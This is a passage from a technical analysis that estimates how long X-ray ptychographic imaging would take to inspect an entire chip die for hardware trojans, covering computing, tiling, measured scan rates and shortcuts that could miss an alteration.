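At 4 nm, the 125-fold increase in pixel readings brings the total to 60 to 100 million GPU-hours, or eight months to more than a year on the whole of Alps. Reconstruction with thirty slices would take 20 years or more. Slice-by-slice reconstruction can work with fewer angles, which would offset part of the increase, but nobody has shown by how much for a piece of chip anywhere near this thick.

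### Neural networks that keep up with the detector

A trained neural network can turn a diffraction pattern into an image of the patch in one step. Mobin and colleagues ran one at about 3,000 patterns per second on a single RTX A4000, a mid-range workstation card. If each of the die's patterns took no longer, processing them all would take 18,500 GPU-hours, and about 330 such cards could keep up with a megahertz detector.

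*Real-Time Atomic-Resolution Electron Phase Imaging without Probe Calibration via Ptychography-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports processing electron data even faster, at about 20,000 beam positions per second on a Tesla T4, an inexpensive older GPU. That rate was measured with the data already in the GPU's memory. It fell to about 3,700 per second when patterns arrived one after another and the timing included moving data and joining the patches.

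Using networks to speed up reconstruction reduces accuracy in ways that matter for finding a hidden change. Vong and colleagues state that their networks do not match the resolution or fidelity of iterative methods and are meant for steering experiments. A network trained for one beam also failed when the beam was very different, although a single network could learn four beams at once. One result is particularly worrying for an inspector. When a network trained on smooth artificial textures was given patterns from a chip, its image captured only coarse structure and included a regular grid of dots that came from the training. The spacing of the dots matched the finest detail in the training textures.

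The system that Mobin and colleagues built has a further weakness for inspection. When patterns arrive faster than the network can process them, the system fills the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring patches. This is sensible for a live preview, but in an inspection it would replace an altered cell in a gap with an estimate based on its surroundings. The team did improve accuracy by retraining the network during the experiment on results from a conventional solver, which reconstructed 16 patterns per second. This retraining cut the network's error by up to half.

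A safer approach is to use the network to help the iterative solver, which still produces the final image. *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction* (2026) uses a network to improve the guess after the first five or ten passes, then continues with ordinary passes. This converged faster and fitted the measured patterns better than the standard method, but took 1.5% to 4.2% more computing time for the same number of passes. The last passes still compare every pattern with the image, so they have a good chance of correcting features the network invented.

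Live feedback may not need a network. *X-ray Ptychography at the Edge* (Gao, Karakuzu and colleagues, 2025) reports that efficient iterative programs on GPUs beside the beamline can give feedback during a fast scan. *A Hybrid Architecture for Real-Time Experiment Feedback in X-ray Microscopy* (Bachmair, 2025) describes a similar aim at Diamond, with the work split between computers at the beamline and in the cloud. For a die that spends days or months in the beam, such a preview would be useful mainly for noticing drift early.

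### Dividing the die into tiles

A single projection of the whole die has 10^8 patterns. Stored as 4-byte numbers, they take 26 TB, which would fill the memory of about 280 H100s. But no GPU has to hold them all, because each pattern depends only on the patch of die under the spot. Two regions a few micrometres apart share only the beam that illuminated them.

According to the memory formula of Muriithi and colleagues, a tile of about 0.35 mm by 0.35 mm fits on one H100 with their method. The die would need roughly 800 tiles per projection and 1.6 million separate jobs in total, each taking 20 to 30 minutes. Ten times as many GPUs would finish in about a tenth of the time for the same number of GPU-hours, so computing affects the price of an inspection more than its duration. With a present-day detector, which needs 95 days to record the die, 200 to 400 H100s could process the data as fast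 as the data arrive. Keeping up with a megahertz detector that finishes in 2.3 days would take 9,000 to 15,000 H100s.

Experience with large machines supports this. Dong, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *High-Performance Multi-Mode Ptychography Reconstruction on Distributed GPUs*, found that the running time stayed nearly constant when they increased the data and the number of GPUs together, which is what a die requires. Wang, Tsaris and colleagues (2022), in *Image Gradient Decomposition for Parallel and Memory-Efficient Ptychographic Reconstruction*, spread a small electron dataset of 16,632 positions over 4,158 GPUs, four positions each, and reconstructed it in 2.2 minutes. Although neighbouring tiles had to exchange corrections constantly, the speed rose more than in proportion to the number of GPUs, probably because smaller pieces make better use of each GPU's fastest memory. A die has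 so many patterns that it would not need to be divided that finely.

The 3D step can also be split into tiles that are computed separately, because the die is flat. At a tilt of 61 degrees, a ray moves 18 µm sideways while it crosses 10 µm of circuit, so a tile needs projection data from its own area and a margin of about 9 µm on each side. With 1,000 layers of voxels, a tile 40 µm wide takes up 64 gigabytes, and the margin doubles the area from which it needs data. In an object as thick as it is wide, every ray through the middle also crosses material far outside the tile, which causes errors in the image.

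### Where tiling goes wrong

*Tomosaic* (Vescovi, Du and colleagues, 2018) joined tiles from ordinary X-ray tomography into images of about 10^12 voxels, a thousandth of the number for the reference die. The program first corrected each tile's position by finding the shift at which its overlap with the next tile matched best. Small differences in brightness between tiles still left seams, which became rings in the 3D image, so the program blended the overlaps at several levels of detail. It also searched for the centre of rotation, because a wrong centre smears small features into arcs.

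Ptychography can reconstruct each tile slightly out of place, because shifting the beam and the sample together by the same amount produces identical diffraction patterns. In a memory block, where the same cell repeats thousands of times, two overlapping tiles also match almost equally well when they are misaligned by a whole cell. Vescovi and colleagues limited their search for the best alignment to small shifts around the position recorded by the stage. For a die, this works if the stage is accurate to less than half a cell.

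Small errors can also add up. If each of the 28 joins along one side of the die were off by 5 nm in the same direction, the far edge would be out by 140 nm, seven times the resolution. But inspection doesn't require a seamless picture, so the program can match each tile to the design file separately, which keeps the errors from accumulating. The overlaps only need to be wide enough for any altered feature to lie wholly inside at least one tile.

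Moving the data is harder to parallelise than the computing. In the typical ptychography job that Vescovi and colleagues timed, the transfer took 11 seconds and the computing 2,259, so the network hardly mattered. For the reference die on a machine as large as Alps, the transfer would take longer than the two to three days of computing. Sending 26 PB over a 100 Gbps connection would take 24 days, and even the compressed 5 PB would take five. The same problem appears on a smaller scale within one computer. Yu and Nikitin (2021), in *Scalable and accurate multi-GPU based image reconstruction of large-scale ptychography data*, had to design their program around the slow links between some of the computer's GPUs.

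When a scan takes months, sending each tile as soon as it has been scanned means that most of the delay overlaps with the scan. A two-day scan would need GPUs beside the synchrotron or a connection to them of about 1,000 Gbps, or 200 Gbps with compression. The GPUs would also have to be reserved, because waiting in the queue for a shared cluster made the running times of the Argonne jobs vary by more than half an hour.

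## How long one die takes: measured rates against the ideal

The limits worked out so far assume that the equipment runs at full speed without pauses. Real scans are much slower. The table lists four scans of real chips, all performed at the Swiss Light Source before its upgrade. The last column gives the time it would take to scan the whole reference die at the same rate and resolution.

| Scan | Size | Resolution | Time | Reference die |
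|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat image, 2014 | 500 × 290 µm | 40 nm | 70 minutes | 34 days |
| Laminography overview, 2019 | 300 × 300 µm, about 4 µm deep | 500 nm | 30 hours | 3.8 years |
| Laminography fine scan, 2019 | Disc 40 µm across, 4 µm deep | 19 nm | 60 hours | 545 years |
| Burst ptychography, 2024 | About 130 µm³ | 4 nm | 40 hours | 35,000 years |

### Why the flat image looks so fast

The chip in the first row was one of the institute's own, made in a 110 nm process and etched to 10 µm thick. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) gives the resolution as 40 nm half-period. A half-period is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps, so it is the same measure as the 20 nm set for the reference die. The beam was 10 µm wide and moved in steps of 3.5 µm on average, which gave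 almost 12,000 diffraction patterns.

Paul Scherrer Institut's *Fast scanning coherent X-ray imaging using Eiger* reports a rate above 25,000 resolution elements per second (squares here, since the image is flat). Dividing the number of elements imaged by the full 70 minutes gives about 20,500 per second, so the higher figure probably excludes some idle time.

By the fourth-power law, a flat image of the reference die at 20 nm would take 16 times as long as at 40 nm, or about 18 months. That is probably too low an estimate for a 3D image, even though a 3D image needs no more photons in principle. A 3D image has to detect a piece of copper only 20 nm thick, whereas in a flat image the full thickness of a wire adds to the contrast.

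In a test at the Diamond Light Source, Batey and colleagues imaged a pattern in gold 250 nm thick and resolved about 50 nm with some 300,000 photons per square micrometre. That is about 750 photons for each 50 nm square, a twentieth of the roughly 15,000 that the formula gives for a 50 nm cube of copper in silicon.

The Advanced Photon Source has produced a larger flat image of a chip, more than 550 µm by 600 µm. The smallest visible features are about 38 nm. *High-speed and large field-of-view imaging via X-ray fly-scan ptychography* reports that speed was limited by the detector, which ran at 3,000 frames per second. Neither image separates the wiring layers, so an inspector could not tell which layer an extra wire was in.

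### The fine scan of 2019

The two laminography scans used a 16 nm generation chip measuring 2.5 mm by 2.5 mm. The team had polished it until 20 µm of silicon was left. The fine scan covered a disc with an area of 0.00126 mm², so the reference die has room for about 79,600 such discs:

79,600 × 60 hours = 4.8 million hours = 545 years.

Two corrections lower this figure, and a third could raise it. Relaxing the resolution from 18.9 to 20 nm saves a fifth of the time. The beam also covered a rim around the disc, out to a diameter of about 50 µm, where the image was poor because too few angles overlapped. In a scan of a whole die, those exposures would contribute to the images of neighbouring areas, which saves about another third. However, the reference die's circuit layer is 10 µm deep instead of 4 µm, and could need up to 2.5 times as many projections. A range of 300 to 1,100 years would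 cover these corrections.

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, list 2,872 projections of 67 seconds each, or 53 hours in total. Each projection had 485 diffraction patterns, so each pattern took 0.14 seconds. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* gives an exposure of 0.1 seconds for a later measurement on the same instrument. According to Holler and colleagues' description of LamNI, the stage needed up to 40 milliseconds to settle after a typical step. The exposure and settling time add up to the same 0.14 seconds. If the exposures in 2019 were also 0.1 seconds, the detector was recording for about 70% of each projection.

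The other seven hours or so come to 8 seconds per projection, most of which is probably spent turning the chip. The rotation stage floats on air while it turns. It then has to realign the mirrors that track the chip's position and settle back onto its base before the next projection can start.

The team also cut a pillar 10 µm across from the same region and imaged it by ordinary tomography, which took 914 projections of 90 seconds each, or 23 hours. Laminography covered 16 times the area in 2.3 times the measuring time. Its vertical resolution was worse than that of the pillar scan, even after the program filled in the missing cone using assumptions about the chip's materials.

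### What limited the overview scan

In *Chip Scan*, Holler and colleagues attribute the pace of both scans to limited flux, which is plausible for the fine scan but not for the overview. By the fourth-power law, the overview, at 500 nm, needed about 490,000 times fewer photons per unit area than the fine scan at 18.9 nm, and it covered only 72 times the area. If photons had been the limit, the overview would have taken half a minute. It actually took about half as long as the fine scan and produced around 200 voxels per second, compared with the fine scan's 40,000.

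The time went on movement, it seems. The fast part of the stage can travel only 100 µm, and slower motors have to make any longer move. For the overview, the team divided the area into 25 patches and recorded 35 patterns on each, at 300 angles. Each patch took 14 seconds. At the fine scan's 0.14 seconds per pattern, the patterns would account for 5 of those seconds, leaving 9 for moving to the next patch and getting ready. (The exposures may have been longer, in which case the moves took less.)

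For a whole die, this overhead alone adds up to nearly six years during which the detector records nothing. The reference die has 10,000 fields of 100 µm by 100 µm, and visiting each of them at 2,000 angles takes 20 million long moves of 9 seconds each.

### The 4 nm scan of 2024

The burst ptychography scan recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second at 4 nm. Physics Today gives the measuring time as 40 hours, which makes about 2 billion elements, or the contents of a cube 5 µm on each side. At the same rate, the 1.6 × 10^16 elements of the reference die would take

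1.6 × 10^16 / 14,000 = 1.1 × 10^12 seconds,

or about 35,000 years. The sample was a small piece measured by tomography, so the figure leaves out the longer path through a slanted die and the long moves of the stage.

By the fourth-power law, though, the same scan's 35,000 years at 4 nm corresponds to only 57 years at 20 nm. The 2019 fine scan corresponds to about 430 years at 20 nm, so better methods had made imaging nearly eight times faster on the same ring. Progress had been slow between 2014 and 2019. *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* reported about 3,000 elements per second at 22 nm in 2014, for a piece of coated porous glass, and the 2019 fine scan reached about 3,900 at 19 nm.

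The team found that the main cause of blur was a slight wobble of the X-ray beam, which the program could correct because the exposures were short. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* describes a second improvement, a reconstruction method that handles samples at least ten times thicker than the depth of focus without dividing them into slices. At 4 nm and 10 keV, the slanted circuit layer of the reference die is 30 times as thick as the depth of focus, so this method would only partly overcome the limit.

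The circuit layer of the reference die has a volume of 1 mm³. Du and colleagues cite an estimate that an electron microscope would take eight years to image that volume of brain tissue with 16 nm voxels, cutting away the tissue as it goes. This voxel size corresponds to a resolution of about 32 nm, at which the 2024 X-ray rate gives just under nine years. The two times are about equal, though chips are harder to cut than brains. However, a laboratory can install several electron microscopes, which it cannot do with synchrotrons, and six electron microscopes working together imaged 1 mm³ of brain in less than six months.

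### Results from 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Holler still used the 2024 scan to show what the Swiss microscopes can do, and gave no scan time for the refitted beamline. In a 2025 account of that scan, the same team wrote that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection of microchips. The team was working on scanning methods that use a chip's layered structure.

*Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (June 2026) reports a resolution better than 8 nm at 12.4 keV at HEPS. Mirrors can therefore focus the beam of a new ring well enough for very sharp images, and much of the expected gain in flux depends on using them in place of zone plates. But the sample was a standard test pattern, and the result is little help in estimating how long a chip would take.

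*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* used an X-ray lens instead of ptychography to image a region of a 2 mm by 2 mm chip, which was glued to a plastic disc with resin. The researchers kept the beam off the resin because it could melt or degrade and let the chip shift. An inspector who images the whole die cannot avoid the resin this way, and will need a mounting that survives the beam or holds the die only by its outer edge.

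Laboratories without a synchrotron have poor prospects at 20 nm. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that a sharper image also needs a smaller source, whose photon output falls at least as fast as the square of the resolution. Combined with the fourth-power law, this makes the imaging time grow as the inverse sixth power of the resolution. The laboratory instrument of Fonseca and colleagues would need 900 years to image the reference die at 75 to 80 nm, and about 3 million years at 20 nm. It is instead meant to examine small regions for chip factories that need an answer within about a day.

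### Testing the forecasts

The scientists who made the Swiss scans published several forecasts of scan times with more flux. Woo (2020), in *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging*, reports one of 3 hours for 300 µm by 300 µm at 50 nm. *Chip Scan* forecasts less than 30 hours for 1 mm² at 50 nm, and Levi and Aeppli forecast the same time for 1 cm² at 250 nm. The last two forecasts assume the 10,000-fold gain in coherent flux, and the first is consistent with that assumption.

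The next table shows all three recalculated with that gain. Its columns differ in which 2019 scan they start from and in how fast the time grows as the resolution gets finer.

| Forecast | Published time | Overview, inverse cube | Overview, inverse fourth power | Fine scan, inverse fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 mm² at 50 nm | 3 hours | 3 hours | 30 hours | 32 seconds |
| 1 mm² at 50 nm | Under 30 hours | 33 hours | 14 days | 6 minutes |
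| 1 cm² at 250 nm | Under 30 hours | 27 hours | 53 hours | 1 minute |

The published times fit an inverse cube law when scaled from the overview scan, although the match for 1 mm² is slightly off. The 2 nm forecast in *Chip Scan* follows an inverse fourth power law, so the paper appears to use two different laws.

When the detector or the stage limits the speed, scan time follows the inverse cube of the resolution because it depends on the number of resolution elements. More flux doesn't shorten such a scan, so the 10,000-fold reduction in time doesn't apply. When photons are the limit, more flux does help, but the time follows the inverse fourth power. The area forecasts combine the inverse cube with the full gain in flux, and they start from a scan that photons did not limit.

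The forecast of 1 cm² at 250 nm may still come true, because such a coarse image needs very few photons. It takes about 1.3 × 10^7 frames of 530,000 pixels each. A present-day detector running at 3,000 frames per second could record these in about 70 minutes if the stage kept up and the beam were wide enough, but no stage has come close to that speed. Batey and colleagues took three hours to image a 20 µm cube at 250 nm. At that rate, the reference die would take 43 years, or three and a half years with the faster readout they expected. At 250 nm, an inspector could see only the coarse upper wiring.

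Levi and Aeppli also wrote in 2022 that improvements "should enable the mapping of entire chips within hours", without giving a resolution. Dividing 545 years by 10,000 gives about 20 days for 1 cm² at 19 nm. The small chip the team used would take 30 hours. Imaging 1 cm² in 12 hours would mean accepting a resolution of about 48 nm, which is too coarse for the lowest wiring of a 7 nm chip. In the same article, Levi and Aeppli acknowledged that scanning the full 12 mm by 12 mm at the highest resolution would be impractical on the equipment of the time.

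Physics Today's more careful forecast is that the 2024 scan, which took 40 hours, could in theory take one hour after the upgrade. The forecast assumes the same sample and resolution, so it doesn't rely on a scaling law. The new ring alone should provide close to this 40-fold speedup, which would cut the imaging time for the reference die to about 900 years at 4 nm.

### From 20 days to 100 minutes

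Even after a 10,000-fold gain, the fine scan would take 20 days, nearly 290 times the ideal 100 minutes for the reference die. Most of that gap comes from lower flux. The ideal assumes 1.4 × 10^14 coherent photons per second, while the rebuilt cSAXS should deliver about 5 × 10^12, a factor of 28 fewer. The scan's slightly finer resolution accounts for another factor of 1.25. Of the remaining factor of about eight, the wasted rim around the disc accounts for a factor of 1.6, and settling and turning account for about 1.5 if the exposures were 0.1 seconds.

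The remaining gap is a factor of just over three, but this understates the excess because the 100 minutes assume the cautious photon total. A chip as thin as the Swiss one should need only about an eighth of that total, so the fine scan seems to have used something like 27 times as many photons as the formula requires. Gaps in the detector and the wobbling beam would explain part of this, and the flux that reached the chip may have been lower than estimated. The eightfold improvement by 2024 suggests that experimenters can eliminate much of the excess.

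Imaging the die in 20 days also requires everything else to speed up along with the flux. Each pattern would take 14 microseconds instead of 0.14 seconds, so the detector would have to record 72,000 frames per second. The old stage would be too slow. It took 40 milliseconds to settle at each position, which would add up to about 140 years for the whole die, however bright the beam.

Continuous scanning removes that wait, but it lowers the image quality for a given dose unless the sample moves by less than one resolution element per frame. Holler and colleagues stopped at each position for this reason. At 20 nm of travel per frame, the reference die would take 10^13 frames, or almost four months at a million frames per second. The program could instead correct for the blur, but this would take much more computation.

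### The limits side by side

The table below compares the three limits for the reference die. "Old" means the coherent flux of cSAXS before the upgrade and a good step-scanning stage at 200 positions per second. "Current" means the flux measured at the ESRF's ID16A and a 530,000-pixel detector that records 3,000 frames per second continuously. "Ideal" means the flux and the megahertz detector that Du and colleagues hoped for. The photon times use the cautious total. The computing times use the standard method, on 1,000 H100 GPUs for "old" and "current" and on the whole Alps supercomputer for "ideal". The "old" case uses modern GPUs because old data can be processed on new computers.

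| Resolution | Equipment | Photons | Frames | Computing | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | Old | 1.8 hours | 6 days | 25 minutes | Frames |
| 250 nm | Current | 5 minutes | 70 minutes | 25 minutes | Frames |
| 250 nm | Ideal | Under 1 second | 1.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes | Computing |
| 20 nm | Old | 5 years | 32 years | 5 weeks | Frames |
| 20 nm | Current | 84 days | 95 days | 5 weeks | Frames |
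| 20 nm | Ideal | 100 minutes | 2.3 days | 3 days | Computing |
| 4 nm | Old | 3,200 years | 4,000 years | 12 years | Frames |
| 4 nm | Current | 144 years | 33 years | 12 years | Photons |
| 4 nm | Ideal | 43 days | 9.5 months | 13 months | Computing |

Photons matter more as the resolution gets finer, because the number needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the resolution, while frames and phase-retrieval computation grow as the inverse cube. On current equipment, the photon limit overtakes the frame limit just below 20 nm. Thinning the die cuts the photon times by a factor of eight, so at 4 nm the time on current equipment falls to 18 years and recording frames is again the slowest step.

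Computing is the slowest step in the ideal rows by only a small margin, and an inspector with more GPUs could change that. At 4 nm, computing could take far longer than the table shows. If the program has to divide the die into 30 slices, the time on 1,000 H100s rises from 12 years to about 350.

At 20 nm, the slowest limit for the old equipment is 32 years, compared with 57 years implied by the 2024 scan and 430 years implied by the fine scan of 2019. Real experiments have been about two to 13 times slower than that limit, which is a reason to plan with measured rates and treat the table as a lower bound.

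A 40-fold gain over the 2024 rate, from a new ring alone, would cut the time to image a full die at 20 nm to about 17 months. The full 10,000-fold gain would cut it to two days, or to 16 days if applied to the rate of the fine 2019 scan. A fully rebuilt beamline might image one reference die in between two days and about two weeks, but only with a stage and a detector that no beamline has yet combined. With the largest detector now on the market, recording the frames alone would take 17 days.

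## Ways to image less, and what they can miss

The times given so far are for imaging the whole die at one resolution, from enough angles to reconstruct the circuit without assuming much about it. An inspector could save time by measuring less. But someone who hides a trojan may know what inspectors tend to leave out, so a shortcut that works on chips without trojans can still miss one.

### A coarse survey and fine scans of chosen regions

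In *Chip Scan*, Holler and colleagues report that the Swiss laminography instrument can make an overview scan and then a fine scan of any chosen region, without a change of setup. An inspector might survey the reference die at 250 nm and image only 1% of it at 20 nm. Imaging the whole die at 20 nm takes 95 days with a present-day detector, so the fine scan of 1% would take about a day.

Full-field X-ray microscopy looks like the better tool for the survey, because the Swiss stage lost so much time moving between patches. A glass capillary concentrates the beam on the chip, a zone plate behind the chip acts as a lens, and a camera records the whole field at once. The method doesn't need coherent light, so it can use far more of a synchrotron's photons than ptychography can. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* even uses a rotating diffuser to make the beam less coherent.

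At the upgraded Advanced Photon Source, this team recorded 1,200 projections of a 20 µm by 20 µm chip region in about a minute, and the images show features of 50 nm. The reference die has 250,000 such regions, so scanning them all at this rate would take about 174 days. That excludes moving between regions and alignment, which currently takes longer than the scan itself. Scaling the 2024 ptychography scan to the same resolution by the fourth-power law gives about 18 months for the die. The team plans to cover samples of several millimetres by joining many fields of view into a mosaic.

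A survey at 250 nm could be much quicker. The camera's images are about 3,200 by 2,400 pixels, so with a lens that made each pixel 125 nm wide, one field would measure 400 µm by 300 µm. Covering the die would take 825 fields, or about 14 hours at a minute each. The microscope would need different optics, but it should have enough photons, since coarse features need few per unit area.

### What a 250 nm survey shows of the lowest wiring

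At a pitch of 40 nm, about six wires fit side by side in one 250 nm element. The lowest layers are only a few tens of nanometres thick, so the element probably spans more than one layer. The survey merges these wires and layers into a single value, roughly the amount of copper in the element.

An extra wire 20 nm wide and 40 nm high, running across the element, adds copper equal to 1.3% of the element's volume. This shifts the phase by an average of 0.0019 radians over the element at 10 keV. Detecting this shift takes 3.6 million photons per element before absorption, according to the photon formula, whereas an ordinary 250 nm survey needs only about 600. A full 20 nm image puts 14.5 million photons on the same area, so a survey that could detect the wire would need about a quarter as many photons as the full image.

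Even with more photons, measuring the amount of copper wouldn't be enough to tell whether an element contains a trojan. If copper fills a quarter of the element, wires that come out 5% wider than designed add about as much copper as the extra wire does. And a trojan that reroutes existing wires may not change the amount of copper at all.

The survey can still reveal a missing block, a change to the coarse upper wiring, or logic where the design is empty. A simple gate in a 7 nm process is roughly as wide as one survey element, so 100 gates added to an empty corner would alter about 100 neighbouring elements. If those gates instead replaced logic of similar density, the survey could easily miss them.

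So the inspector can't use the survey to choose which 1% to scan finely when the trojan is small. The inspector could pick the most important circuits, such as those that store signing keys, but an attacker could predict that choice and put the trojan elsewhere. If the inspector picks at random, the chance of covering one small trojan is 1%.

### Fewer angles, with a network to fill the gaps

Another approach is to scan the whole die at full resolution but from far fewer angles. With so few views, many circuits fit the measurements about equally well, and ordinary reconstruction smears the layers into each other. A learned reconstruction method instead produces a solution that looks like a circuit.

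Kang and colleagues tried this on the piece of a 16 nm chip from the 12.5-hour Argonne scan. In their method, Attentional Ptycho-Tomography, a program first makes a rough 3D image from two rounds of correction, with only five slices in depth. A neural network then turns the rough image into a sharp one with 280 layers, each 14 nm thick. They trained the network on pairs of rough and sharp images of blocks 1.8 µm across, with the sharp images made from all 349 angles. They then reduced the number of angles until quality dropped noticeably, at about 29, and narrowed the range of angles from ±70° to ±17°.

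The network in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* starts with random settings, and a program adjusts them until projections calculated from the network's 3D image match the measured ones. The network doesn't learn from example circuits. With so few projections, many images would match the measurements. The network's structure and a penalty that favours uniform areas with sharp edges narrow the choice.

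| | Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (2022) | Self-supervised laminography (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | 29 of 349 | 125 of 2,000 |
| Measuring time | 12 times shorter | 16 times shorter |
| Measuring and computing together | 108 times shorter | 9.6 times shorter |
| Training data | Other parts of the same chip | None |
| Standard of comparison | Image from all 349 angles | Image from all 2,000 angles |

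The factor of 108 comes mostly from computing. In the original reconstruction, phase retrieval took 362 of the 381 hours, and the new method replaces nearly all of it. (Kang and colleagues give a gain of 105 for computing alone, but the overall gain can't be larger than the gains in both beam time and computing. Their timings imply a computing gain of about 147.) The factor of 12 matters more to an inspector short of beam time, because it would cut the 95 days for the reference die to eight. A factor of 16 would cut them to six.

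Both teams also used 12 or 16 times fewer photons, because they imaged fewer angles at the same exposure. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls with the square root of the photon count, so a copper detail with an SNR of 5 in the full scan would have an SNR of 1.4 or 1.25 in the short one. If the final image shows such a detail clearly, much of that clarity comes from assumptions about what circuits look like. The inspector could avoid this loss by exposing each remaining angle for longer, but the scan would then need as many photons as the full one, though in fewer frames.

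A few angles can be enough for a coarser chip. Fonseca and colleagues used a laboratory instrument to reconstruct a 130 nm generation circuit from seven rotation angles. The instrument's wide detector records a range of directions at each angle, so the seven together span 78.5 degrees.

### What the error measures leave out

Kang and colleagues used four measures of error:

- **Bit error rate** is the share of voxels that the method wrongly labels as metal or as not metal.
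- **The Dice coefficient** measures how far the metal in the two images overlaps. It is twice the number of metal voxels they share, divided by the total number of metal voxels in both.
- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the brightness of the two images rises and falls together.
- **Multi-scale structural similarity** compares local patterns of brightness at several levels of detail.

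The 2023 team relied mainly on the bit error rate and the correlation. By both measures, its network beat standard reconstruction from the same few angles, and its advantage was clearer at 125 angles than at 250.

These are averages, so they are nearly useless for judging the risk from a trojan. Kang and colleagues tested their method on a volume of about 600 million voxels. If the network erased a false connection 40 nm on each side, which fills about 23 voxels, the bit error rate would rise by 4 in 100 million.

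The full reconstructions used as standards of comparison have weaknesses too. Both teams left out the layers that these reconstructions showed unclearly. Kang and colleagues shrank the diffraction patterns before reconstruction to save computing time, then used another neural network, trained on circuit images, to sharpen the projections. Their standard may therefore contain details that aren't in the chip, and they had no design file to check it against. The full image in the 2023 study had voxels of 27 nm, too coarse to show 20 nm features.

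Kang and colleagues trained and tested on separate regions of one chip, so both regions shared the same design rules and imaging conditions. They write that features at 45 degrees, for example, would require retraining. A trojan may also be unlike anything in the training data, and neither study included an altered circuit.

The self-supervised method has an advantage in that it has no stock of normal circuits to copy from. However, its penalty for unevenness also suppresses faint, isolated details, such as a small trojan in noisy data. The team made the penalty 100 times weaker at the depths with the finest wiring, which should help. Some fine features look clearer in the method's image than in the full one, but the team concedes that this comes "at the cost of quantitativeness", so brightness is a less reliable guide to how much metal is there.

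### Using the right angles in a chip

Chip wires mostly run in two perpendicular directions. When the beam runs along the side of a wire, the edge looks sharp and scatters X-rays far from the centre of the diffraction pattern. From an oblique angle, the same edge looks like a gradual slope and scatters almost no X-rays that far out, so high-resolution measurements at those angles add little.

In 2023, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues reported a test of this on a chip in *Data-driven ptychographic X-ray tomography*. They measured the chip at 30 nm from all angles, then with 3 nm pixels from fewer than 30% of them. For comparison, they recorded the remaining 70% at high resolution. The image from the smaller set of measurements was better, which they attribute to radiation damage in the fully measured chip. The coarse scan adds little time, so the method should be roughly three times faster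 than measuring every angle finely.

*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* reports that by 2025 the same group was also adjusting the exposure settings for each projection, but it gives no figure for the gain. The 2023 test used ordinary tomography, but a slanted die should have similar favoured angles, because the beam still lines up with the sides of the wires twice per rotation for each wire direction.

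This seems the safest of the shortcuts. A factory that adds a wire with its normal process must follow the same design rules, so the new wire scatters most strongly at the angles the inspector measures well. Someone who edits a finished chip with an ion beam has more freedom, and a connection at an unusual angle might be imaged at only 30 nm resolution. Such edits tend to be larger than the finest wires, though, so the coarse scan has a fair chance of detecting them. For the reference die, a threefold gain would reduce 95 days of recording to about a month.

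### Letting the measurements choose the next angle

In an adaptive scan, a program uses the data collected so far to choose the next measurement. *Diffusion Active Learning* (Barba, Kirschner and colleagues, 2025) first trains a generative model on earlier images of similar objects. The model then produces several images that all fit the measurements so far. A program finds the angle at which these images differ most, the instrument measures that angle, and the cycle repeats.

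The team tested the method on slices of a real Swiss chip image, using simulated projections from 180 possible angles. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 3 decibels when the average squared error halves. The model's reconstruction reached 24.3 decibels with 20 evenly spaced angles and 27.2 when the method chose the 20 angles. Across the datasets, the method needed up to 4.3 times fewer measurements than a competing method for the same quality, but that best case was a composite material, not a chip. For lung scans, choosing the angles brought no clear benefit, probably because lungs have no preferred direction.

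Barba and colleagues warn that the learned model can bias the image when the sample is unlike the training data, especially if the aim is to find small defects. The method could also miss a trojan because it chooses where to measure more closely by looking for differences between images that all come from a model of normal circuits. If none of those images contains the trojan, they all match at that spot, and the program doesn't measure it more closely.

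The same problem arises when a scan varies the exposure across the die. Coarse or empty areas need fewer photons if the chip matches its design, but an empty area is also a convenient place to add circuitry. If an inspector exposes these areas less, a trojan there would have to be larger to be seen.

### Testing for a difference from the design

An inspector who has the design file only needs to decide whether the die differs from it, and that can take fewer photons than working out the circuit from scratch.

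An image that can show any possible circuit has to make every 20 nm element visible on its own. A test can add up the evidence over a whole alteration. If the alteration covers *m* elements, the combined SNR is √*m* times that of a single element, so each element needs

*n* = SNR² / (2*φ*²*m*)

photons. For an extra wire 20 nm thick and wide and 400 nm long, *m* is 20. The inspector doesn't know where to look, so the test has to try the whole die and should use the stricter SNR of 8 to avoid false alarms. It still needs only about an eighth of the photons of an image with an SNR of 5. For an alteration of one element, it saves nothing.

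The test can also use fewer angles, because it doesn't have to separate the layers from scratch. With 50 angles instead of 2,000, a present-day detector would record the reference die in 2.4 days. Supplying an eighth of the photons for a thinned die would take about a day and a half at the flux measured in Grenoble. These are best-case estimates, and no experiment on a chip has confirmed them yet.

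The main difficulty is that untampered chips also differ from their design files. Holler and colleagues write that manufactured wires can deviate considerably from the intended shapes, even when every connection is correct. If the beam crosses 2 µm of copper in total, a 1% error in thickness shifts the phase as much as an extra 20 nm of copper. The program would have to allow for gradual differences in thickness and width while still reporting sharp local ones. Inspectors could remove some of this variation by comparing the die with another of the same design that they have already imaged in full.

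In the only reported experiment, described at the start, the Swiss and Californian team planted an error in a design file. A program located the mismatch automatically. It could detect fake wiring patterns of varying density and places where the metal was missing. In another part of the layer, the team confirmed that all the connections matched the file.

The team made these comparisons with a 3D image of the layer from the X-ray data, so the experiment supports automated comparison but doesn't show that it can work with fewer photons or angles. The long wires in the published image also have a pitch of 576 nm, much coarser than the tightest pitch in a modern processor. Holler and colleagues expect that design files will eventually allow measurements with fewer projections. The Swiss Data Science Center's *CHIP* project has the same aim for chips with features below 20 nm.

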